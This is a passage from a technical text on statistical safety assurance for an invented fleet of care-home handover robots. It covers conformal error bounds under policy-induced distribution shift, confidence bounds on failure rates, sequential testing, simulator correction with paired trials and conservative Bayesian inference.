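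The planner's 5% bound allows up to 50,000 breaches per million handovers, while the operator claims fewer than one blow to the head per million. If one breach in 10,000 led to such a blow, the fleet would cause up to five per million handovers, or about one every 100 days. To meet the claim, the safeguards would have to prevent a blow in all but one of every 50,000 breaches, even if nothing else went wrong.

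## Keeping error bounds valid when the robot and the people around it change

A conformal bound holds only if the next handover is exchangeable with the calibration handovers. A weekly release can break this assumption because residents react to what the robot does. Suppose version 13 stops the glass farther from each resident than version 12 did. Residents now lean forward and stretch for it, so their hands end up farther from the predicted positions. The operator recalibrates, gets a larger bound and widens the clearance, so the next version stops the glass even farther away and residents stretch more.

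Collecting more data does not solve this by itself, because the data always describe how people reacted to the previous clearance.

### Following the loop from week to week

Suppose the invented fleet sets each week's clearance r, in metres, equal to the conformal bound from the week before, and each extra 10 cm of clearance adds 4 cm to the bound:

r(next) = 0.30 + 0.4r

| Week | Clearance in use | Bound from that week's data | Shortfall |
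|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 m | 0.420 m | 0.120 m |
| 2 | 0.420 m | 0.468 m | 0.048 m |
| 3 | 0.468 m | 0.487 m | 0.019 m |
| 4 | 0.487 m | 0.495 m | 0.008 m |

The clearance r settles at 0.50 m, the solution of r = 0.30 + 0.4r. Each week, the gap between the clearance and 0.50 m shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size. While the clearance is converging, the robots leave less room than they need, and the shortfall is largest in the first week after the change.

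With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.4, the clearance would grow from 0.30 m to 0.66 m, then 1.09 m, then 1.61 m, with each increase 20% larger than the last. It would never settle, and the robots would soon be unable to reach the table. A loop like this settles only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

The starting clearance also matters. If the operator starts at 1.00 m with the original slope, the clearance falls to 0.70 m, then 0.58 m, and stays above what the residents' reactions require. But this works only because the bound grows with the clearance. If residents flinched more when the arm came closer, a wide clearance would produce small errors, which would lead the operator to choose a clearance that was too narrow.

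### Reweighting old handovers

Sometimes the new policy changes only how often each situation occurs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reuse old calibration data in that case. Each old record x gets a weight, called a *likelihood ratio*:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of situation x before and after the change. If a situation has become four times as common, each old record of it counts four times as much. The operator adds up the weights of the old scores, from the smallest score upward, until the sum reaches a fraction 1 − a of the total weight, where a is the permitted error rate. The score at that point is the bound. The total includes the weight of the new handover, whose score the method treats as infinite because it is still unknown.

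Suppose the calibration set holds 100 handovers by version 12, which approached 90 residents from the left and ten from the right. Version 13 will approach 60% from the left and 40% from the right. Each calibration handover from the left therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, and each one from the right gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The prediction errors were at most 6 cm for approaches from the left. The arm partly hid the hand in approaches from the right, and the ten errors there were 7, 8, 9 and so on up to 16 cm.

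Without weights, the bound at a 10% error rate is 7 cm, the 91st smallest score, but under version 13 it would hold in only about 64% of handovers. With weights, the bound is 15 cm for an approach from the right and 14 cm from the left.

The 14 cm bound is wider than necessary, since no left-hand error exceeded 6 cm. With only two situations, the operator would do better to calibrate each side separately. Weights are more useful for features that vary continuously and have no obvious groups, such as the height of a resident's hand or the light in the room.

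### How a few large weights shrink the sample

The weighted calibration set carries less information than its size suggests, because a few records make up much of the total. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also used, gives the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the 100 handovers have an effective sample size of about 50. If version 12 had approached only two of the 100 residents from the right and version 13 approached half of them that way, the two right-hand records would each have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be about eight.

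In that second case, the method could not give a finite bound for an approach from the right. The new handover's own weight would be 25 out of a total of 125, or 20%, so the old scores would hold only 80% of the weight, and a finite bound requires them to hold at least 90%. If version 12 had never approached from the right, the new handover's weight would be infinite and the old data would not help.

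Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they split at random 5,000 times. The target was 90%:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary bound | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs, ordinary bound | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with the true weights than it did without a shift. The coverage of an ordinary bound calibrated on only n_eff records varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

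### Known weights and estimated weights

The operator can calculate the weights exactly when a program chooses the situation with known probabilities. For example, a scheduler outside the learned policy might pick the side of approach at random, choosing left with probability 90% one week and 60% the next. More often the operator has to estimate the weights, because a flow policy does not output the probability of its movements and nobody knows in advance how residents will sit when a different robot comes towards them.

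Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method requires many new inputs but no measurements of the prediction errors on them, so the operator could use camera images from version 13 before anyone had measured where the hands went.

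In the wing-noise test, two kinds of classifier each gave 91.0% coverage. But the data had only five input variables, and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which would have made that input's weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues prevented this by limiting the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Camera images have far more than five dimensions, so a classifier could probably tell the two weeks apart by a new tablecloth and produce extreme weights that have little to do with prediction errors.

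The more serious limitation for a care home is that the method assumes a given situation still leads to the same range of outcomes. If residents have learned to tug at the glass, a different hand movement now follows the same image from the same side. Reweighting the old records cannot correct for this, because none of them shows the new habit.

### Data that the robot has chosen for itself

A learning robot may also choose its next task based on all the data it has collected so far, for example by practising the handovers where its predictions are least certain. Each new record then depends on the earlier ones, and the weights above are no longer enough.

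Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a weighted conformal bound exists for practically any kind of dependence. Their general version weights each ordering of the records by its probability, instead of treating all orderings as equally probable. Computing this directly is infeasible, because 99 calibration records and one new case have 100! orderings, a 158-digit number. It also requires knowing the probabilities.

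Both problems become manageable if the agent chooses only the inputs and the probabilities of the outcomes for each input stay the same. The outcome probabilities then cancel out of the weights, leaving only the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs, which its program can supply. To limit the computation, Prinster and colleagues used only the last few choices, which makes the weights approximate.

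They tested this on simulated protein design, in which an agent repeatedly retrained a neural network and favoured proteins with high predicted fitness. With weights based on the last three or four choices, coverage stayed at or above the target for all ten steps. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with a version that allowed for only one step of feedback. In a second set of tests, the agent selected the examples whose predictions were most uncertain, and the weighted method kept its coverage for 70 steps.

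Some of the protein intervals were infinitely wide. If a robot's bound on the position of a hand were infinite, the robot could not move near the resident at all. Prinster and colleagues found that they could keep the intervals finite without losing coverage by limiting how strongly the agent favoured some inputs over others. The care-home operator could do something similar by requiring every version to approach from each side in at least 10% of handovers, as long as both sides are safe. Then no old record would get a very large weight because of its side of approach.

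### Adjusting the bound after every error

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does not try to describe the shift. It tightens or loosens the bound according to recent errors:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

Here, a is the target error rate, a(t) is the error rate the system uses to calculate the bound for handover t, and g sets the size of each adjustment. The value err(t) is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a failure lowers a(t) by 0.009, which widens the next bound. A success raises a(t) by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one failure.

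This rule has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, even if residents change their habits every day. Adding up the adjustments over T handovers gives

a(T+1) − a(1) = gT × (a − observed error rate)

The left side cannot grow without limit. If a(t) falls to zero or below, the bound becomes infinite and cannot fail, so a(t) rises again. If it reaches 1 or more, the bound always fails, so a(t) falls. It therefore stays between −g and 1 + g. Starting from a(1) = 0.1, it can move by at most 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, so

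|observed error rate − a| ≤ 0.91 / (0.01T) = 91/T

After 1,000 handovers, the guarantee allows a gap of 0.091, so the error rate could be as high as 19.1% instead of 10%. The guaranteed gap falls to 0.01 only after 9,100 handovers. The whole fleet makes that many in less than five days, but a single robot with its own bound would take about 228 days. Convergence may be faster in practice, but it is not guaranteed to be.

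A larger g shortens the wait but makes the bound less stable. With g = 0.05, the gap falls to 0.01 after 1,900 handovers, but three failures in a row would take a(t) from 0.1 to below zero, and the robot would have to stop.

### A run of errors inside a good average

This guarantee limits the average error rate but not when the errors occur. Over 9,100 handovers, a 10% error rate allows 910 failures, and all of them could involve the same few residents. A rule that repeatedly gave nine infinite bounds and then a bound of zero could also achieve a 10% error rate, but its bounds would be useless to the robot.

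A more likely problem arises if the robot updates its bound all day, including when nobody is moving. If it makes 100 easy predictions about people asleep in armchairs and every bound holds, then with g = 0.01, a(t) rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The robot then enters the dining room at lunchtime with a bound designed to fail twice as often as the operator intended. If people there behave unpredictably, it takes about eleven failures in a row, all close to people, to bring a(t) back to 0.10.

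The operator can reduce this problem by keeping a separate a(t) for predictions within reach of a resident. But those predictions are fewer, so the guarantee takes longer to become useful. The rule also depends on checking after each handover whether the bound held, which is possible for the position of a hand but much harder for a bruise. The rule responds only after an error, so it cannot replace the fixed safeguards.

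### Calibrating on simulated reactions

The robot could instead work out how people will react before it moves. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a robot crossing a crowd does this by alternating between planning and simulation. It plans a path as if its predictions of people's movements were exact, simulates how people would respond to that path, and measures the prediction errors in the simulation. It then calculates new conformal bounds from these errors and plans again, usually three times, before it carries out part of the plan.

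The researchers compared this method with bounds calibrated on simulated crowds that contained no robot, and with two versions of adaptive conformal prediction. Each method had 100 simulated runs among ten people. Coverage here means that the bounds contained a person's actual position at all five predicted time steps, or 1.25 seconds:

| Calibration method | Coverage | Reached the goal without a collision | Average time |
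|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.35 s |
| Adaptive, averaged over people | 89% | 99% | 11.60 s |
| Adaptive, worst case over people | 91% | 98% | 11.66 s |
| Simulated reactions | 93% | 98% | 11.12 s |

Simulating the reactions improved the bounds and saved a little time, but it did not reduce collisions. A difference between 98 and 99 successful runs could easily be due to chance. All four methods, even the one that ignored the robot, exceeded the 75% coverage that the theory required.

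The guarantee against collisions is much weaker than these results suggest. It holds only if the loop converges, meaning that the last plan produces the same human behaviour as the one before it. Even then, the probability of avoiding everyone at every step is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − aNT, where a is the error rate for each person and step, N is the number of people and T is the number of time steps. With a = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for the same crowd would require an error rate of 0.1% for each person and step.

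The simulated people were also unusually easy to predict, because the same collision-avoidance model controlled them in both the test and the robot's own simulator. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of simulation worked almost as well as ten, and expect that real people would require more rounds. For handovers, the operator would need a simulator of how residents reach for a glass, including the resident with a tremor. Without data on how she reacts, the simulator's model of her would be a guess.

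### Carrying a bound over to the next policy

Another approach is to limit how much people's behaviour can change when the policy changes, and add that amount to the bound in advance. This is the idea behind Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their method works in rounds:

1. The robot starts with a clearance wide enough to be safe.
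2. It carries out its current plan many times, and engineers record how people move.
3. The engineers calculate a conformal bound q from these recordings.
4. They add an allowance for the effect of the next change in policy, which gives the new clearance.
5. The robot plans again with the new clearance, and the process repeats.

The allowance in step 4 depends on two sensitivities. The first, β, limits how far people's paths can move when the robot's commands change by a given amount. The second, L, limits how much the commands change when the clearance changes. Their product, κ = βL, therefore limits how far people's paths can move for each metre of change in the clearance. The new clearance has to satisfy

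r(next) ≥ q + κ |r(next) − r|

The new clearance appears on both sides because the allowance depends on a policy that the engineers have not yet computed. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r(next) = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r(next) = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r

In the invented loop, κ is 0.4. At a clearance of 0.30 m, the week's data gave a bound of 0.42 m. Adopting that bound left the clearance 4.8 cm too small the following week. The formula instead goes in a single step to (0.42 − 0.12)/0.6 = 0.50 m, where the loop settles. It narrows the clearance more cautiously. Starting from 1.00 m, where the data give a bound of 0.70 m, it allows a reduction only to 0.79 m.

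If κ is 1 or more, widening the clearance may increase the required clearance by at least as much, so the formula cannot guarantee a safe value. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need a stricter condition, κ below 1/3, to prove that the rounds converge. Apart from sampling error, the distance from the settling point after each round is at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times its previous size, and this factor is below 1 only under that condition. The invented loop settles even with κ at 0.4, so the condition is not necessary for convergence.

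The allowance also grows with the length of the plan, because small differences accumulate. In a simple model where earlier differences in position neither grow nor fade, β can grow with the square of the number of time steps, so a robot that plans two seconds ahead might need about four times the allowance of one that plans one second ahead.

### What the simulations found

The main test involved a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away more strongly as the car came closer. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage with 95% confidence in the calibration.

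With the allowance, the clearance shrank from its wide starting value and settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units, and coverage stayed at the target. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the clearance had stabilised. The likely reason is that the pedestrian hardly reacted to a distant car, so the first recordings contained only small errors. That made the next clearance too narrow, and the car came close enough to provoke a much stronger reaction. Two methods that never recalibrated used a clearance of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell almost to zero.

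In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. Its clearance shrank from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and about 1.02 m after five, with coverage above 90%. But no collisions occurred with any method, even those without the allowance. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the changes in policy. This test also used κ = 0.6, which the convergence proof does not cover.

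These results support the allowance when people react strongly to the robot, but all the reactions were simulated. In a care home, nobody knows β. A resident may ignore a slightly faster arm for weeks and then suddenly pull her hand away, which no smooth limit describes well. The theory also assumes that people keep reacting by the same rule, but residents learn from the robot over time. The invented fleet's retrained policy also changes much more than the clearance, so the operator would have to bound the effect of all those changes.

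There may also be too little data. To get 95% confidence in the calibration, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the permitted error rate a with a − √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of runs. This requires at least 150 runs for a 10% error rate and 14,979 for a 1% error rate, which is more than the 14,000 handovers the fleet makes before the next version arrives.

### Several robots in the same room

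*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots. Robots that work together affect each other's errors, so the method does not treat those errors as independent. Each complete mission contributes one score for each type of robot, for example the largest error of any robot of that type. A team of six robots on one mission therefore supplies one calibration case per type rather than six.

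The same caution applies to care-home robots in a shared dining room. If one noisy lunch unsettles everyone, the operator may learn little more from 40 handovers in that room than from one. If the operator counts each robot's lunch shift as one mission, and no two robots share a room, the fleet has 350 cases a week rather than 14,000.

Cherenson and Panagou choose the rank of the calibration score with a binomial calculation that requires much less data. At 95% confidence, a 1% error rate requires at least 299 cases, so 350 would be just enough. The 1% would then refer to the share of lunch shifts with an excessive error, rather than the share of single handovers.

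Their method also has a sensible fallback. If no new margin satisfies the conditions, the robots return to the wide margin they started with.

In one of their simulations, six drones of two types shared the weight of a load. The margins covered errors in the force each drone applied. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins held in 99.93% of missions for the lighter drones and 96.11% for the heavier ones, against a target of 90%. The average of the largest position errors fell from 10.5 cm without margins to 7.7 cm, but the typical error rose slightly, from 5.3 cm to 5.6 cm.

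The researchers calculated the drones' sensitivities, 0.106 and 0.324, from equations of motion and known limits on the errors. All the simulated changes stayed below these two values. No such equations exist for a resident, so the method is better suited to interactions between robots than to the handover.

### Choosing a method for the fleet

| Method | Main assumption | What it guarantees | Data needed |
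|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Only the mix of situations has changed | Coverage for the next case, if the weights are correct | Old errors, plus known weights or many new inputs |
| Weights for data chosen by an agent | Each input still leads to the same range of outcomes | Coverage for the next case, if the weights are exact | The probability of each choice |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None about how the data change | The long-run error rate only | The result of every prediction |
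| Simulated reactions | The simulator matches real people, and the loop converges | Coverage for the current plan | A realistic simulator |
| Iterative updates with an allowance | A known limit on how strongly people react | Coverage after each update, with stated confidence | A safe starting clearance and new runs in each round |
| Multi-robot version | Known sensitivities and independent missions | Coverage for each type of robot after each update, with stated confidence | A safe starting margin and many complete missions |

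The operator of the invented fleet could combine several of these methods. It could start each new version that passes its release tests with a wide clearance and narrow it only after collecting data under the new policy. Weights could correct for known changes, such as a different side of approach. An adaptive bound could widen the clearance further after a run of errors, but never narrow it below the calibrated value.

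To estimate how strongly residents react, the operator could alternate at random between two safe clearances, say 0.60 m and 0.70 m, and calibrate a bound for each. If the bounds were 0.54 m and 0.58 m, the slope would be 0.4. But if each bound could be wrong by 1 cm, the slope could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, so the operator could not tell whether the slope was below 1/3. The operator would also have to repeat the test every few months because residents get used to the robot.

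## Measuring how often the robot fails

The operator of the invented fleet claims fewer than 1 drop in 100 handovers. To check this, somebody has to count the drops, either in new handovers or in the records of past ones. An error bound on a predicted hand position cannot confirm the claim.

### What a record without failures supports

Suppose every handover fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n handovers in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, engineers find the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

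(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, and the chance of failure is the same in each, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n. The 95% means that if the whole test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound from any one test.

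| Limit on the failure rate | Handovers needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 days |
| 1 in a million | About 3.0 million | 4.1 years |

Even if none of a version's 14,000 handovers fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.1 in 10,000, so this method cannot show that any single version meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

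A zero-failure test can also reject robots that meet the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 handovers, a robot that fails once in 2,000 on average has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 handovers without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

### When some handovers fail

With k failures in n handovers, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

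Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n handovers fail. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. The upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the p at which k or more failures have a 2.5% probability. This is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval.

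Version 12 dropped three objects in 1,000 handovers. The upper bound on its drop rate is 0.77%, so the test supports the claim of fewer than 1 in 100. It would have supported the claim with up to four drops. The two-sided interval is still wide, from 0.06% to 0.87%. After a full week at the same rate, with 42 drops in 14,000 handovers, it would narrow to between 0.22% and 0.41%.

Published robot evaluations are much smaller. Most studies report success rates from perhaps 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Thirty trials with no failures still leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reanalysed LBM 1.0, an unusually careful study with 50 real and 200 simulated trials per policy on each task. Even a perfect score would give upper bounds of 5.8%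 for the real trials and 1.5% for the simulated ones. In the phone-packing experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two of 120 trials failed, which gives an interval from 0.2% to 5.9%. At 2,000 handovers a day, that range means 4 to 118 failures a day. Samples of this size can show that one policy completes many more tasks than another, but they are too small to support the drop claim.

### Which handovers to count

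The bound applies only to the mix of handovers in the test. If staff run the test on each other on quiet mornings, the bound may not hold for residents or at busier times. A better plan is to draw past requests at random from the logs and repeat them with the same kind of resident, object and time of day.

Even a representative sample gives little information about small groups. If residents with tremors receive 2% of the handovers, a test of 2,995 handovers includes about 60 to them. If all 60 succeed, the operator can conclude that the failure rate for that group is below 4.9%, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000. The operator can test more handovers with these residents, then weight the results by their true share of handovers when estimating the overall failure rate.

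Records from daily service cover the real operating domain at no extra cost. But they exist only for versions of the robot already in use, and staff change the outcomes by intervening. For example, if a nurse catches a slipping tumbler, the log may record a successful handover.

Repeated trials with the same person are rarely independent, so the effective sample size is smaller, roughly:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

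where m is the number of handovers per resident and ρ is the correlation between one resident's outcomes. Take 3,000 clean handovers, ten each with 300 residents. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 1,580, and the bound nearly doubles to 0.19%. If ρ is 1, they count as 300 and the bound is 1%. Unfortunately a clean record can't reveal ρ, because every outcome is the same.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled doubt about whether tests are independent. They found that wrongly assuming independence can produce dangerously optimistic claims, and that a failure-free record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few failures. A plausible reason is that a failure followed by successes is evidence that failures do not come in long runs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software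 Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds from failure-free tests without assuming independence.

### Who decides that a handover failed

If staff notice only half the drops, 2,995 handovers with no recorded drop support an upper limit on the drop rate of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. The operator therefore needs a written rule for what counts as a drop, and someone other than the policy's developers to apply it, preferably without knowing which version of the policy was running. Having two people label the same sample of videos gives a rough estimate of how often they disagree.

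Events in which a safeguard intervened are harder to label. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. When it allows the movement, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. When it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used.

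The same problem arises when the wrist sensor keeps the gripper shut. The resident may not have been holding the glass, so the safeguard prevented a drop, or she may have been holding it lightly and had to wait for her drink. Both can be logged as "handover failed". Salako and Muhammad found that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their calculations assume the labels are correct, so doubtful labels would add uncertainty.

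### Stopping a test early

An operator who checks the results every evening and stops as soon as they look good can pass an unsafe robot more often than the 5% of the time that a test at 95% confidence allows. Suppose the true drop rate is exactly 1 in 100, so the robot should fail. The operator plans to pass it after 299 handovers without a drop. If there is one drop, the operator continues to 473 handovers and passes the robot if there are no more. If there is a second drop, the operator continues to 628 handovers and passes the robot if there is no third. Each of these tests would be valid by itself, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%, but together they pass the robot 9.3% of the time. *AnyRank* (2026) describes the same effect in robot evaluation and compares it to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant.

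A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks in advance. One simple version keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each success, the operator multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
3. After each drop, the operator multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
4. The robot passes when the score reaches 20.

Here 0.01 is the limit and 0.002 is a guess at the robot's true drop rate. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every handover. A robot with no drops passes after 373 handovers, and each drop adds about 200 more. Version 12, with its three drops, would have passed by its 976th handover at the latest. A fixed-size test that allowed three drops would have needed only 773 handovers, so being able to stop at any time can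 make the test longer. A bad guess in place of 0.002 also makes the test longer, but the result is still valid.

Researchers have used sequential tests mostly to decide which of two policies succeeds more often. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets the evaluator stop early or add trials if the comparison is inconclusive. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than other leading sequential methods. On the LBM 1.0 data, *Beyond Binary Success* reports savings of up to 50% of the real trials and 70% of the simulated ones. Savings are largest when the policies differ a lot, but two weekly versions of the same policy probably differ little. Testing a new version every week also brings back the problem of repeated chances, now across releases.

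### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator can run thousands of handovers overnight, but its success rate may be wrong. Badithela and colleagues correct it with *paired trials*, in which the robot attempts the same task in the same arrangement both in reality and in simulation:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

If the average score in simulation is 0.92, and the real robot scores 0.05 lower on average than the simulated one across the pairs, the estimate is 0.87. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both numbers. It is valid even if the simulator is inaccurate, provided the evaluator picked the real trials at random from the same set of situations as the simulated ones.

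They tested this with a robot arm that picked up toy food and other objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1 with credit for partial success. For one policy they used 60 real objects at a time, with five starting positions each, and up to 700 additional simulated objects. Adding the simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16 wide. By their measure of hardware trials saved, matching that with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 in this test. With a second policy and a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they dropped the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

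More simulation cannot narrow the interval beyond the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the real trials. Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. This condition is hard to meet for drops. Suppose the real and the simulated robot each drop three glasses per 1,000, but in unrelated handovers. The variance of the differences is then about twice that of the real outcomes, and the simulator makes the estimate less precise. At these drop rates, the simulator helps only if it reproduces more than half of the real robot's drops. Few simulators are likely to do so when the glass is wet and the person's hand is unsteady.

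Learned *world models* are an alternative to physics-based simulators. They predict the video that would follow from a robot's actions, and engineers can set up a new scene from an image or a sentence. Badithela and colleagues note that these models also generate events that would not happen and have difficulty reproducing real dynamics. The same correction with paired trials could apply to them, though the researchers left that to future work. If a world model were trained on the fleet's own logs, its training data would include very few drops and none of the new version's movements.

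Other projects make real trials easier to run. AutoEval uses learned models to reset the scene and decide whether an attempt succeeded, so a robot can be tested with little human help. This assumes the automatic judge is right, and its errors would count as labelling errors. RoboArena spreads comparisons between policies over a network of evaluators with the same type of robot. *AnyRank* argues that rankings based on such human preferences are not guaranteed to be correct and can often be wrong. A care home can learn little from either system unless the shared test sites resemble its dining room.

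### Severe harms that almost never happen

Staging the dangerous situation is one way to test the claim of fewer than one blow to the head per million handovers without waiting four years. Suppose a blow can happen only when a resident suddenly stands up, and the logs show with 95% confidence that residents do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 handovers. If the robot then completes 2,995 staged stand-ups with a dummy and never hits it, the chance of a blow during a stand-up is also below 1 in 1,000, again with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than one blow per million handovers, with at least 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that dummies stand up like residents and that the robot can't hit someone in any other way.

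Counting near misses instead of blows does not shorten testing. Suppose the gripper enters the 30 cm margin around a face 14 times a week, or once in 1,000 handovers. The claim then holds if fewer than 1 in 1,000 near misses ends in a blow. But supporting that second figure requires 2,995 near misses without a blow, which takes the fleet 214 weeks, or 4.1 years, the same time as counting blows directly. Near misses are useful as an early warning and for finding causes, but using them to estimate harm requires a known, stable ratio of near misses to blows, and a new policy may change that ratio. For a similar reason, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* against basing safety decisions on the falling trend of takeovers by human drivers in self-driving cars.

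The classic statement of the limits of testing comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the prompt was a set of requirements for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in some critical systems. Supporting that by clean operation takes about 3 billion hours, or some 6,800 years for fifty robots working day and night. They also showed how little a clean record predicts. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after n clean handovers the probability of another n clean ones is

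(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is about one half. After a week without a blow, the chance of a second such week is about even, unless there is other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence too, such as good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, and concluded that adding it to the tests helped but did not close the gap.

Later authors accept this for extreme targets. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that testing combined with strong prior evidence can be enough when the requirement is less extreme. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is such a requirement, while 1 in a million is much harder to demonstrate. Deploying in stages also limits the early risk to a few robots while evidence builds up. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses each stage without failures to justify a limited further period of operation.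 This makes the first residents part of the test, which needs its own justification.

The operator could also keep a safeguard fixed and gather evidence for it over many releases. That is the most promising route for this fleet, but Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the learned part of a system also changes which failures its safety subsystem has to catch. Four incident-free years with a force limiter are weaker evidence if next week's policy moves the arm in a new way.

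### Adding what the operator already knows

Bayesian inference can combine test results with earlier evidence. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. When there are few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can really justify. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) raises this objection to priors chosen for mathematical convenience.

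In *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and use the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1 handover in 1,000 involves a hard contact, meaning one above a set force. Because the fixed force limiter has passed conventional checks, the operator already has confidence θ that the rate is at most a stricter target ε, say 1 in 10,000. With p as the claimed limit, the confidence after n clean handovers is at least

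θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst-case prior puts all the remaining doubt at the limit, where testing is least able to distinguish an unacceptable robot from a good one.

| Prior confidence in the target | Clean handovers needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident of that.

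Much of the reduction in testing comes from the prior. With a 90% prior, the 830 handovers only raise the confidence from 90% to 95%. If the force limiter's checks justified only 50%, the same 830 would raise it to 68%. Under these beliefs, no number of clean handovers can support a limit below ε. A failure also adds more to the required testing than it does in other methods. In one of the car examples, after a single fatality, CBI needed 3.9 billion miles even with the strong prior, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The worst case allows the good robot to be nearly perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that the robot being tested is not the good one.

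### Evidence from the previous version

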